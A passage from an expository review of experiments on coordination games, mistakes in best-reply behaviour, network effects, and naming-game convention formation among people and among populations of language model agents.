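Participants chose the best reply 96% of the time, and Mäs and Nax found that they made costlier mistakes less often. The logit rule fitted the data best at a β of 1.5, which implies these rates:

| Payoff lost by the mistake | Probability of the mistake |
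|---|---|
| 1 unit | 18% |
| 3 units | 1.1% |
| 5 units | 0.06% |

The overall error rate of 4% measures something different from the 5% in Kreindler and Young's theory of fast diffusion, which is the probability that people try an innovation when none of their neighbours has adopted it. In the experiment with a bonus of 1, a participant who prefers blue but has four red neighbours earns 4 units from red and 1 from blue. Choosing blue means earning 3 units less, and its fitted probability is 1.1%. At that rate, the theory does not guarantee fast diffusion for an innovation twice as good as the old strategy. The rate also depends on the stakes. A unit was worth two Swiss francs in the rounds that counted for payment. If it had been worth one franc, and people had responded to money in the same way, the probability would have been 9.5%.

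Even rare mistakes changed what the groups did. If everyone chooses their preferred colour and the bonus is 1, each participant has two matching neighbours and earns 3, but would earn only 2 by switching. Without mistakes, this mixture would last forever. If two participants who prefer blue, with one person between them, then choose red by mistake in the same round, each has three red neighbours and does better by staying with red. The next blue-preferring person on either side also does better with red, so red spreads round the ring. With a bonus of 3, the same two participants would go back to blue at once. All three groups with the small bonus soon agreed on a colour, and all three with the large bonus stayed mixed to the end. The logit rule predicts both results, while best reply without mistakes predicts a lasting mixture in both cases.

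The logit rule failed in the second experiment, where all of a participant's neighbours preferred the other colour. If everyone starts with their preferred colour, each participant sees four neighbours on the other colour and switches to match them. The neighbours switch too, so nobody matches and everyone switches again. With the small bonus, the fitted logit rule predicts that this flipping lasts for all 150 rounds, but all three groups quickly settled on one colour. Best reply assumes that neighbours will repeat their last choice, and participants could see that their neighbours weren't doing so. People are therefore unlikely to sustain patterns that need everyone to switch at once, such as Bhat and Mehta's checkerboard.

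The figure of 96% is partly due to the experiment's design. Mäs and Helbing hid the neighbours' payoffs and the shape of the network, so participants had little to go on except their neighbours' choices.

Mistakes can also help people who are copying one another. Mäs and Helbing cite an experiment by Jacob Goeree and colleagues in which participants made decisions in turn, each seeing the earlier ones. In theory, such a group can follow a few early errors indefinitely. In the experiment, the runs of copying were much shorter because some people acted on their own evidence.

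### Mistakes made on purpose

Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, found a different pattern of mistakes. Their 240 participants, students at a university in Hong Kong, played in groups of twenty for 200 rounds, and each person's payoff depended on what all nineteen others did. Everyone gained by matching the others, but some members of each group earned more from agreeing on action *a* and the rest from agreeing on *b*. On average, 7.6% of choices were not best replies, and this share fell over time.

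Many of these departures were deliberate. In the first of three versions of the game, participants who had just departed from the best reply did so again 53% of the time, compared with 3% for everyone else. When *a* was the best reply, participants who preferred *a* departed from it 2% of the time, and those who preferred *b* did so 21% of the time. Some participants said in exit surveys that they wanted to signal unhappiness with the current convention.

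*Positive feedback in coordination games* (2017) points out that Mäs and Nax also found fewer deviations when the best reply was the participant's preferred option. But they found little sign that deviations came in runs. Their participants didn't know each other's preferences, so they had less reason to expect others to join a protest.

Lim and Neary reject the logit rule because the probability of a mistake depended on the payoff from the best reply but not on the payoff from the alternative. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because each extra person who follows a convention raises the payoff from following it and lowers the payoff from departing from it, in a fixed proportion. The effects of the two payoffs can therefore be separated only by comparing people with different preferences or different conventions.

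If people make mistakes more often in favour of the option they prefer, an innovation that many of them want will get more early adopters than we would expect from the average error rate. Persistence also helps, because someone who sticks with the innovation for several rounds gives their neighbours time to adopt it.

Each theory of mistakes also predicts which convention should prevail in the long run. Lim and Neary list these predictions for their three games, so readers can compare them with the convention the groups eventually reached.

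| | Groups reached | All mistakes equally likely | Logit rule | Mistakes only towards the preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Game 1** | *b* | *b* | *b* | *b* |
| **Game 2** | *a* | *a* | *a* | *b* |
| **Game 3** | *a* | *a* | *b* | *b* |

The theory with equally likely mistakes correctly predicts all three games, although it describes individual participants badly. Its success may be luck, since there are only three games and the predictions assume unlimited time and vanishing noise. The sessions were noisy enough that every group moved between the regions that lead to different conventions at least five times in 200 rounds, and one group did so 27 times.

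### Clustered and random networks in the stag hunt

The stag hunt is a coordination game in which the better strategy is risky. Hunters who go after a stag need each other's help, while a hunter can catch a hare alone. Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013), in *Coordination on Networks*, had 80 students play it with these payoffs for the hunter in each row:

| | Neighbour hunts stag | Neighbour hunts hare |
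|---|---|---|
| **Hunts stag** | 5 | 1 |
| **Hunts hare** | 4 | 3 |

Stag is payoff-dominant and hare is risk-dominant. Hunting stag is the best reply only if more than two thirds of a person's neighbours hunt stag. The planting machine without the compensation fund has the same threshold.

The students played in groups of 20, for 30 rounds on each of four networks. Each student had five neighbours in every network. Two of the networks were random. In the other two, the students formed four cliques of five, and each student was linked to the rest of the clique and to one outsider.

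If people always chose the best reply, the cliques should have helped stag hunting survive. When everyone in a clique hunts stag, they can all keep doing so whatever outsiders do, because each member has at least four stag-hunting neighbours out of five. On the random network, two neighbours who hunt hare are enough to make someone give up stag. About 85% of the students started with stag. If they were spread at random, only about 84% of people would have the four or more stag-hunting neighbours they need to continue, and the share hunting stag would then fall to 81%, then 75%, and keep falling. In simulations of best reply on the actual networks, about 31% fewer agents hunted stag on the random network than on the clustered one.

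The students didn't behave this way. Nearly all of them came to hunt stag on both kinds of network. Slightly more did so on the random one, but the difference could be due to chance. Under best reply, the probability of hunting stag would jump from 0 to 1 at the threshold, but Antonioni and colleagues measured a jump of less than 0.1. Below the threshold, the probability rose gradually with the number of stag-hunting neighbours. Students who had just hunted stag were at least 50 percentage points more likely to choose stag next than students in the same situation who hadn't, either from habit or because some people favour stag. When the researchers gave their simulated agents the students' response curve, the difference between the networks disappeared.

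These students departed from best reply far more than the participants in the colour game. One possible reason is that continuing to choose stag may benefit a player later if the neighbours return to it. In the colour game, the two colours were equally good for the group.

The cliques still had some effect. Two of the eight clustered networks ended divided, with at least one clique playing stag and another playing hare. Because so many students began with stag, the experiment provides little evidence on whether a clustered network helps a population escape from hare.

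### Experiments that found an effect of network shape

Several earlier experiments compared more extreme networks. As Antonioni and colleagues report, Keser, Ehrhart and Berninghaus found that people on a ring, with one neighbour on each side, tended towards the risk-dominant strategy, while people who all dealt with each other tended towards the payoff-dominant one. Berninghaus, Ehrhart and Keser later found that people coordinated less efficiently on rings of eight or sixteen than in groups of three. Everyone had two neighbours, but one cautious person's choice can spread much further on a ring. People on a grid of sixteen coordinated less efficiently than people on a ring who had the same number of neighbours.

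Alessandra Cassar compared rings, random networks and small worlds, each with eighteen people. Players had four neighbours on average and played for about eighty rounds. The small worlds reached the efficient outcome most often. Cassar attributed this to clustering, but there were only ten runs in total, and Antonioni and colleagues doubt that the small differences are statistically significant. In *Equilibrium Selection in Network Coordination Games*, Frey, Corten and Buskens (2012) found no effect of network structure in groups of six. Experienced players in these groups coordinated on the payoff-dominant strategy.

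These results can disagree and still all be correct, because the effect of network shape can depend on the payoffs. Buskens and Snijders (2015), in *Effects of Network Characteristics on Reaching the Payoff-Dominant Equilibrium in Coordination Games*, simulated more than 100,000 networks of up to 25 agents with 81 sets of payoffs. Network shape mattered for only some of those sets. Where it did, agents reached the payoff-dominant strategy more often on dense and centralised networks, and less often on networks divided into loosely connected groups. A review, *Experimenting with Networks* (2025), describes an experiment in which people also coordinated better on centralised networks, where most of them watched the same few individuals.

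First-round choices may matter more than the network. The simulated agents started with each strategy equally often, while most people in Cassar's and Antonioni's experiments began with the efficient one. Theories of rare mistakes address whether a population would ever leave an efficient convention for the risk-dominant strategy. Frey and colleagues doubt that noise pushes people in that direction, based on how their participants reacted when somebody broke an established convention.

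People don't always find the efficient outcome, though. Lim and Neary describe a classic experiment, published by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil in 1990, in which everyone's payoff depended on the lowest effort in the group. Groups above a certain size consistently ended up with the inferior convention.

### Cooperation on fixed networks

In theory, hubs can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma if people copy their most successful neighbours. Carlos Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues tested this in 2012 with 1,229 people, some on a grid and others on a hub-dominated network. Cooperation reached the same level on both. Antonioni and colleagues report that Siddharth Suri and Duncan Watts found no significant effect of network shape on how much people contributed to a public good.

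Gracia-Lázaro's participants seemed to ignore what their neighbours earned, so a cooperating hub's high earnings gave them no reason to copy it. They were more likely to cooperate if they and many of their neighbours had just done so. In 2010, Arne Traulsen and colleagues measured how people on a small grid change strategy and found that they experimented spontaneously more often than many models assume. Frequent experimentation makes it harder for cooperators to keep the clusters that protect them.

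In 2014, David Rand and colleagues reported that cooperation stayed high on fixed networks when the benefit-to-cost ratio was above the number of neighbours. It declined when the ratio was lower, or when the researchers kept moving people to new positions. Rand and colleagues argued that earlier experiments had found no effect because their benefit-to-cost ratios were too low.

The rule's success doesn't show that people copy successful neighbours, as the agents in its derivation do. People who instead return their neighbours' cooperation may also find it easier to keep cooperating when the benefit is high and they rely on only a few neighbours.

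### Influence from beyond direct contacts

In nearly all the models, agents respond only to their neighbours. Miranda, Pereda and colleagues (2024), in *Indirect social influence and diffusion of innovations*, tested whether people also respond to neighbours of neighbours and to people further away. They recruited 592 participants for 21 sessions. Each session used a network of 31 positions, modelled on friendships among physicians, and computer players filled any empty positions. Four positions began with the minority colour, which represented the innovation, and 27 with the majority colour. Participants earned money if they all agreed on a colour, and earned more for agreeing quickly and for agreeing on the minority colour.

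In one setting, participants saw the choices of two direct contacts. In the other three, they also saw the choices of two people who were two, three or four steps away. Miranda and colleagues counted participants as adopters from the first time they chose the minority colour.

| People shown | Adopters, round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two direct contacts | 84.5% | 89.2% | 92.9% |
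| Also two people two steps away | 88.8% | 92.9% | 96.2% |
| Also two people three steps away | 88.8% | 93.4% | 96.2% |
| Also two people four steps away | 85.4% | 91.1% | 94.2% |

To estimate the strength of indirect influence, the researchers fitted a model in which each person's inclination to adopt moves towards other people's. If *u*ᵢ is person *i*'s inclination, it changes at the rate

sum of (*u*ⱼ − *u*ᵢ) over direct contacts + *c*₂ × the same sum over people two steps away,

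with similar terms for greater distances. A person adopts once the inclination passes a threshold. The average estimates were 0.65 for people two steps away and 0.37 for people three steps away, compared with 1 for a direct contact. These estimates varied widely between sessions, with standard deviations of 0.35 and 0.43. The estimate for four steps was 0.51, which does not fit a steady decline, and the researchers left it out of their final model.

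Miranda and colleagues conclude that indirect influence lets an innovation reach 60% of people in about a fifth of the steps. That figure comes from simulations of the fitted model, averaged over 1,000 starting positions. In the laboratory sessions, the innovation began at 13% and had passed 60% by the third round in every setting, so a fivefold difference was not possible. The observed gain from indirect influence at round three was about four percentage points. The model also adds up the influence of everyone at a given distance, although participants saw only two of them.

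Even the smaller gain has another possible explanation. Participants in the indirect settings saw four choices instead of two, so they may have adopted faster because they had more information, regardless of its source. A setting with four direct contacts would have tested this. Participants also had a reason to care about distant people, because they earned the reward only if everyone agreed. A household that shares a planting machine with its neighbours has less reason to watch distant households.

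### Small groups, short sessions and paid students

Of the groups whose sizes appear above, only Gracia-Lázaro's had more than 31 members. Newer work has stayed at this scale. In *The friendship paradox* (Charness, Feri and colleagues, 2026), twenty people occupy the network and play three phases of ten rounds. The main prediction of the theory of network shape is how waiting times grow with the population, and experiments on one small group size can't show this. A session of 200 rounds also can't distinguish a change that takes ten thousand rounds from one that takes ten billion.

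Short sessions are better suited to testing how individuals choose. The evidence supports the assumption that people respond to what their neighbours do, and most of their choices are best replies when they have little other information. How often people make mistakes also depends partly on how much payoff they lose by them. There is less support for the assumption that mistakes are independent accidents, or that people always choose a best reply in games where patience might bring everyone a higher payoff. The assumption that people copy their highest-earning neighbour has the least support in these experiments, although several of them hid neighbours' earnings and so could not have detected such copying.

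Most participants were students or came from university recruitment pools. They typically earned the equivalent of 17 to 40 dollars, and those playing the stag hunt game took about two seconds over each choice. A farmer who may lose a season's crop has much more at stake. If the logit rule holds, the farmer will try a risky practice alone far less often than a student will try a colour, and a new practice will take longer to start spreading. Farmers can also talk to their neighbours and agree to switch together, which Lim and Neary forbade in their laboratory.

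## Naming games among people and among language models

In most of the experiments so far, people chose between two options that the researchers had given them. When people name something new, anyone can invent a name. No name is better than another, and people benefit only from using the same one. The naming game models how a population settles on a name under these conditions. Researchers have compared it with the behaviour of people and, more recently, of language models, which are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next word.

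### A run with four agents

In *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues, including Luc Steels, study a minimal version of a game that Steels introduced in 1995. Each agent keeps a list of the names it knows for an object, and all the lists start empty. At each step, two randomly chosen agents act as speaker and hearer.

1. The speaker says a random name from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
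2. If the hearer doesn't know the name, it adds the name to its list.
3. If the hearer knows the name, both agents delete every other name from their lists.

Suppose Ann, Bob, Cleo and Dan need a name for the village's new planting machine. The table gives their lists after each step.

| Step | Who speaks to whom | Name | Ann | Bob | Cleo | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann to Bob | mip | mip | mip | | |
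| 2 | Cleo to Dan | tor | mip | mip | tor | tor |
| 3 | Ann to Cleo | mip | mip | mip | tor, mip | tor |
| 4 | Dan to Bob | tor | mip | mip, tor | tor, mip | tor |
| 5 | Cleo to Bob | mip | mip | mip | mip | tor |
| 6 | Bob to Dan | mip | mip | mip | mip | tor, mip |
| 7 | Ann to Dan | mip | mip | mip | mip | mip |

At step 5, Cleo was equally likely to say "tor". If she had, she and Bob would have deleted "mip", and only Ann would still have used it.

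Agreement on a single name is an absorbing state, and Baronchelli and colleagues prove that the population always reaches it. As in the voter model, some sequence of steps leads to agreement from any state. For example, one agent might speak twice to each of the others and use the same name every time.

### Why agreement comes suddenly

In a large population, nearly all the early games fail. The number of different names rises to about half the number of agents, and everyone's list gets longer. In a population of 10,000, only about 1.5% of games succeed after half a million have been played (100 per agent).

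As the leading name becomes better known, games that use it succeed more often, and each success deletes rival names from both players' lists. The rivals then succeed less often and become rarer still. In a population of *N* agents, the number of games needed to reach agreement grows as *N* to the power 3/2. The switch from mostly failed to mostly successful games grows more slowly, as about *N* to the power 5/4, so its share of the total time falls to a tenth when the population grows 10,000-fold. Baronchelli and colleagues compare this with the history of real words, which often compete for a while before one of them abruptly takes over.

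On a complete network of *N* agents, the voter model takes a number of rounds proportional to *N* to reach consensus, whereas the naming game takes only about √*N* games per agent. Unlike in the voter model, an agent in the naming game drops a name only after a successful game with a different name, which favours names that many agents already know.

### A name for a stranger's face

Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, had people play a similar game online. In each round, two network neighbours saw the same picture of a face and typed in a name for it. Each earned $0.50 if the names matched and lost $0.25 if they didn't. They then saw each other's answers but never learned who their partners were or how large the group was. Nobody earned anything extra if the whole group agreed.

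The groups of 24 played on a ring or a random network, where everyone had four neighbours, or in a well-mixed group, where anyone could meet anyone. On the ring, people kept meeting the same partners, and in some groups half the pairs matched as early as round 4. But different regions settled on different names. After 25 rounds the success rate was still below 75%, and no name had ever reached more than 45% of a group. The random networks did no better. People in the well-mixed groups matched less often at first, but by rounds 20 to 22 they were all using the same name. Groups of 48 behaved the same way, and a well-mixed group of 96 agreed about as fast as the groups of 24.

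This is the reverse of Ellison's result, in which a better strategy displaces an old one quickly on a ring and very slowly in a well-mixed population. Centola and Baronchelli attribute the difference to payoffs. When no name is better than another, people in a region that uses one name have no reason to switch to a neighboring region's name. The sessions lasted only about 30 rounds, so they can't show how long the regional names would have survived.

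### How large a minority can overturn a convention

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, studied what it takes to replace a name that everyone already uses. They recruited 194 people for ten well-mixed groups of 20 to 30. Once a group had agreed on a name, the researchers' confederates began using a different one in every round, forming a committed minority.

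In five groups the minority made up at most 21% of the group, and by the final round only 6% of the other participants, on average, were using its name. In the other five it made up 25% to 31%, and most participants in each group adopted its name. Two of the groups differed by a single confederate, and the minority succeeded only in the one with the extra confederate.

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, describe a model in which each agent uses the name it has heard most often in its last *M* interactions as hearer. With *M* = 12, this rule correctly predicted about 80% of the participants' choices. In simulations, it gives a threshold of 24.2% for the size of the committed minority. As in the voter model, any committed minority would eventually win, but below the threshold the old convention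 is metastable.

The threshold rises with memory, to about 40% at *M* = 100. If a quarter of all speakers use the new name, an agent that remembers four interactions will have heard it in at least three of them about 5% of the time. With a memory of twelve, the new name is in the majority only 1.4% of the time, and with a memory of a hundred, practically never. Each agent that switches makes the new name more common, so these chance majorities can start a cascade.

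Group size hardly changes the threshold, but the threshold is less sharp in small groups. In simulations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents, the threshold stays at 24.2%. In a group of 24 that plays for about 45 rounds, any minority between 20% and 30% may succeed or fail. Results from ten groups are therefore consistent with a threshold near 25%, but they don't determine it precisely.

Centola and colleagues stress that the 25% threshold is not universal. In their simulations, less than 10% is enough if people value the new convention twice as much as the old one. The threshold was also about 10% in earlier simulations, in which agents chose at random among the names they knew. Participants in the experiment had used their shared name for only a few dozen rounds, and people may resist more when a custom matters to them.

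### Language models that play the game

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, replaced the people with copies of a large language model (LLM). Each of the 24 copies received text containing the rules, a list of ten letters to use as names, and a record of its last five interactions. It gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The researchers instructed each copy to maximise its own points and did not mention a group.

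The researchers tried four models released in 2023 and 2024. With three of them, all the copies were using the same letter by round 15, but the oldest model took longer. Successful games became more common along nearly the same curve as in the naming game, and populations of 200 agreed about as quickly.

In the classical naming game, every letter is equally likely to win, but in these populations some letters won far more often than others, even with models whose first choices showed no preference. Ashery and colleagues traced the cause in Meta's Llama 3.1, using the letters Q and M. With no history, the model chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with chance, and after one interaction its choices were still evenly split overall. A bias appeared only in the third interaction, when an agent that had first played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 85% of the time. With the letters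 swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time, so populations drifted towards M.

Ashery and colleagues describe this as a collective bias that individual agents lack. But the bias is in how each agent responds to its history, and a test with an empty memory cannot detect it.

The same asymmetry affects lock-in. The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. The extremes are not strictly comparable, because the model with the lowest figure played in a larger group with a shorter memory. In Llama 3.1, the convention on the weaker letter collapsed with no committed agents, so for these populations agreement is not always an absorbing state.

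### Negotiation or a shared preference

Copies of one model have the same training, so they may all lean towards the same name and agree with little negotiation. Their training data may also have included descriptions of the naming game, and critics have argued that the results could reflect memorised experiments. Bin Tareaf tested models with this dispute in mind.

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the game with twelve models small enough to fit on a single consumer graphics card. Ten formed conventions. In the original set-up, every agent saw the ten names in the same order. When each agent received its own order, seven of the eight models tested agreed in every run but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. They were still 2 to 28 times faster than simulated agents that followed the classical rules. Bin Tareaf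 concludes that a shared preference for certain names drives much of the agreement, although some negotiation takes place when agents see the names in different orders.

Language models that follow the majority in their memory could agree faster than agents in the minimal game, which pick at random from the names they know, even if the models had no preferred name. Speed alone therefore doesn't establish that they have one.

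Committed minorities also had less effect on most of these models than on people. A minority of 20% overturned the convention in two of the nine models tested, one of 30% did so in two more, and one of 40% in another three. In the remaining two, the convention survived even a 40% minority. The results depended heavily on the prompt's wording and layout. Phi-3, a Microsoft model, formed a convention in 90% of runs when a sentence described the agent's character, and in none when a table gave the same description. Results from one model with one prompt are therefore weak evidence about language models in general.

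### Two mistakes a hearer can make

In the minimal game, a hearer accepts every name it knows and no others. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) let a language model make this decision in populations of 50 to 150 agents. They describe the hearer by the probability π that it accepts a name it knows and the probability φ that it accepts one it doesn't. Whenever the hearer accepts a name, both agents keep only that name.

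Suppose that two names remain, that φ is zero, and that Ann knows only "mip" while Bob knows both. If Ann speaks, Bob drops "tor" with probability π. If Bob speaks, he says "mip" half the time, and he then drops "tor" with probability π. The other half of the time he says "tor", and Ann adds it to her list. Since either is equally likely to speak, the expected change in the number of agents who know only "mip" is

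π/2 + π/4 − 1/4 = (3π − 1)/4.

If π is above 1/3, agents who know a single name tend to convert those who know both, and the more common name extends its lead. De Nobili and colleagues show that with both kinds of mistake, the lead grows on average when

3π − 2φ − 1 > 0.

The left-hand side is 2 in the minimal game. If a hearer accepts everything, as in the voter model, π and φ are both 1 and the expression is zero, so neither name has an advantage.

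Among the three models tested, Mistral behaved almost like the classical hearer. Raising the decoding temperature, which makes a model's answers more random, led Llama to accept more unknown names and miss more known ones. Llama agents took about four times as long to agree at the highest temperature as at the lowest. Phi-3 rarely accepted unknown names, but it missed 25% of known ones at the lowest temperature and 70% at the highest. In groups of 150, Phi-3 agents still agreed faster at high temperature, because at the lowest temperature each agent accumulated more than thirty names. The fitted trend over all group sizes is weakly in the opposite direction, so the effect of temperature on Phi-3 remains unclear.

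The prompt gave the hearer its list of names and asked whether to add the new one, and the simulation counted "yes" as recognition. A model that took the question literally would answer "yes" to exactly the names missing from its list. The formula holds for any hearer described by these two probabilities, but De Nobili and colleagues did not test other wordings, so the measured values may apply only to this prompt.

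### Memory and fixed networks

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, placed 16 copies of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on the eight networks from Mason and Watts's experiment, where each agent has three neighbours. Four are compact, with short paths between agents. The other four have longer paths and mostly consist of clusters with few links between them. They ran 432 simulations of 1,600 interactions each and queried the model for every choice.

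| | Compact, memory of 2 | Compact, memory of 10 | Clustered, memory of 2 | Clustered, memory of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions that match at the end | 99.6% | 85.2% | 94.2% | 89.1% |
| Interactions before the population settles | 419 | 615 | 926 | 190 |

Here, a population has settled when the number of letters in use stops falling, even if several remain. Clustered populations with long memories settled fast because each cluster soon kept to its own letter, like the regions on Centola and Baronchelli's ring. Agents that connected different clusters matched their partners less often because they kept receiving conflicting letters.

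The rule that best described the agents' choices was to expect the next partner to do what recent partners had done. Centola and colleagues modeled people with nearly the same rule, and there too a longer memory makes the convention an agent has been hearing harder to displace.

Saab and Abdallah (2026), in *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, found that models need some memory to end in agreement. None of the 45 well-mixed groups of ten without memory did so. Every group with memory agreed at some point, but some later fell out of agreement. Groups of Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized model, were unanimous at the end of only 6 of 18 runs, while groups of its smaller and larger versions were unanimous at the end of all 18.

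Saab and Abdallah also varied how agents were paired in groups of four different models. When only agents with similar preferences could meet, 21 of 126 groups with memory ended in agreement, compared with 78 when the same number of pairs per round was chosen at random. This was partly because the similarity rule left some agents without a partner for long periods.

### Very large populations built from recorded answers

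Querying a language model for every choice is too expensive for a population of many thousands, so Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, reused recorded responses. With two words to choose from and a memory of five interactions, an agent can have at most 1,365 histories. An earlier study had extracted the probability of each answer for every history that can occur, using four models and eleven pairs of words such as "he" and "she". Passaro and colleagues simulated up to 100,000 agents that drew their answers from these probabilities.

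In three of the four models, agreement was fastest on a complete network and slowest on a random network where everyone had four neighbours. In the most extreme case, a model took twelve times as long on the random network as on the complete one. With 16 neighbours each, the same model never took more than 1.8 times as long.

The network changed which word won in only two of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, "she" beat "he" in every run on a complete network of 10,000 agents, but "he" won 95% of runs on the random network. Llama agents choosing between "young" and "old" never reached agreement on large complete networks but always did on the random one. This agreement disappeared when the simulation reshuffled the links before every interaction, so it depended on agents meeting the same neighbours repeatedly.

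The position of a committed minority in the network mattered more. In a hub-dominated network of 10,000 agents, the median share needed to overturn a convention was 3% if the committed agents were the hubs, 16% if they were placed at random, and 35% if they were the agents with the fewest links. Hubs take part in more interactions, so other agents hear a committed hub more often. With random placement, conventions were generally easier to overturn on sparse networks than on complete ones, but Llama's stronger conventions were harder to overturn on sparse networks.

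The tables closely reproduced the results of simulations that queried the models directly, so they are good evidence of what these recorded responses lead to in a large population. They don't show how agents would behave with longer memories, a wider choice of words or the freedom to discuss which word to use.

### Mixed populations and the stronger model's word

In *Who is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) built populations of 24 from three models of different strength in the same family, with eight copies of each. Each model had its own meaningless five-letter label, and at the start this label filled all twenty places in each copy's memory. A speaker then produced one of the three labels, and the hearer stored it in place of the oldest label in its memory. The prompt included no offer of a reward and no instruction to agree.

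In all seven families tested, the strongest model's label won most often. To explain this, Minegishi and colleagues use an energy function, as in the Ising model, but one that depends only on the average share *x* of each label in what the agents say:

*E* = −½ × sum of *w* *x*² over the labels.

Here *w* is the assertion strength of the model that started with the label. The population tends to move towards lower energy, and the energy is lowest when everyone agrees on the label with the largest *w*. For the Gemma 4 family, the fitted strengths were 3.44 for the largest model, 3.19 for the middle one and 2.52 for the smallest. If only the largest and smallest models' labels remained, the smallest model's label would tend to grow only once its share exceeded 3.44/(3.44 + 2.52), or 58%. Chance still overturned this tendency fairly often in the simulations, and the largest model's label won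 78% of the time.

An agent with a large *w* exaggerates the majority in its memory. If 60% of its stored labels are the same, it says that label more than 60% of the time. An agent with *w* = 0 would say each label in proportion to its share of the agent's memory, much like copying a random neighbour. Since every agent begins with a memory full of its own label, a strong majority-follower keeps repeating that label for longer, and the other agents' memories fill with it. Its influence therefore resembles that of slow switchers in the voter model.

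The researchers estimated the strengths from the same simulations that the energy function explains, so the function partly describes those results. Its predicted round-to-round changes in the shares had a correlation of 0.65 with the actual changes. In a separate test, three models of nearly equal size from different families won 39%, 36% and 25% of the time, with no clear leader.

Mixed populations do not always agree, however. Saab and Abdallah found that some groups containing different model families stayed divided, even though the families met often and copies of each model could agree among themselves. Hearers received the other family's label but did not keep it for long.
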